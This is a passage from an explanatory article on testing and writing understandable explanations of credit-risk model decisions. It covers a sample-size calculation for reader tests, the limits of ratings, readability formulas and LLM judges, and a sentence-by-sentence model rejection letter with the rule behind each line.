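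Such a test can be fairly small. Suppose a bank compares two versions of a letter and wants to detect a difference between 60% and 80% correct answers. With one answer per reader, the number of readers needed for each version is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[0.6\times0.4+0.8\times0.2]}{(0.8-0.6)^2}\approx78$$

The 1.96 and 0.84 are the usual values for a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting smaller differences requires many more people.

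Quality ratings are easier to collect, but they don't show whether a reader can spot a wrong score. This is true of the participants' ratings in the study by Truss and colleagues and of the checks that came before them, in which the main author compared the generated texts with expert explanations and two LLM judges scored the texts. Readability formulas show even less, because swapping "raised" for "lowered" would hardly change a text's reading level. In the two-stage study, the best texts reduced the required reading level from US school grade 22, which is postgraduate level, to about 13, which is still difficult for many applicants.

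Readers' confidence is also a poor substitute. For the manipulated weeks in the electricity study, the LLM judges tended to be more confident when they were wrong. LLM judges can help discard weak drafts, but Lukassen and colleagues say studies with people are still necessary.

### A corrected letter for the loan applicant

This letter assumes the bank has records of 50 similar borrowers and a model that puts the applicant's risk at 26% for a 24-month loan and 22% for a 12-month loan. A program could fill in every sentence. A language model might smooth the transitions, but its output would need the same checks.

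| Sentence in the letter | Rule it follows |
|---|---|
| Before you read on, please check these details: you asked for a 48-month loan, you have low savings and you have no checking account. | The reader first checks what she knows. A warning about unusual values would come before this sentence, but she has none. |
| We refused your application because we estimate your risk of default at 34%, and we refuse loans at 25% or more. | A program copies the score and the limit, and no word such as "likely" replaces the number. |
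| Of 100 applicants with an estimated risk like yours, we expect about 34 to default before the end of the loan and 66 to repay. | The frequency comes with its group, its period and both outcomes. |
| This estimate is uncertain: we have records of only 50 similar borrowers, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 19 to 45 in 100. | The uncertainty has its own sentence and comes from repayment records, not from the language model's confidence. |
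| The average applicant has an estimated risk of 20%. | The reader learns the starting point for the contributions. |
| The length of your loan raised your estimated risk the most, by about nine percentage points, and your low savings raised it by about six. | Fixed wording gives the order, direction and size of each effect. |
| Having no checking account lowered it by about four points, so this was not a reason for the refusal. | The letter keeps a surprising sign and prevents the obvious misunderstanding. |
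| Everything else in your application together added about three points. | The contributions add up to the score. |
| These figures show how our model calculated your score, not why people default. | The letter adds no reasons or causes. |
| With everything else unchanged, your estimated risk would have been 26% for a 24-month loan, which we would still have refused, and 22% for a 12-month loan, which is below our limit. | Any statement about a different loan comes from rerunning the model. |
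| A shorter loan would mean higher monthly payments, and this calculation does not take them into account. | The letter states what the rerun left out and does not promise that a shorter loan would be easier to repay. |
| If any of the details above are wrong, please tell us, and a member of staff will correct them and recalculate your score. | The reader has a next step that does not depend on trusting the model. |
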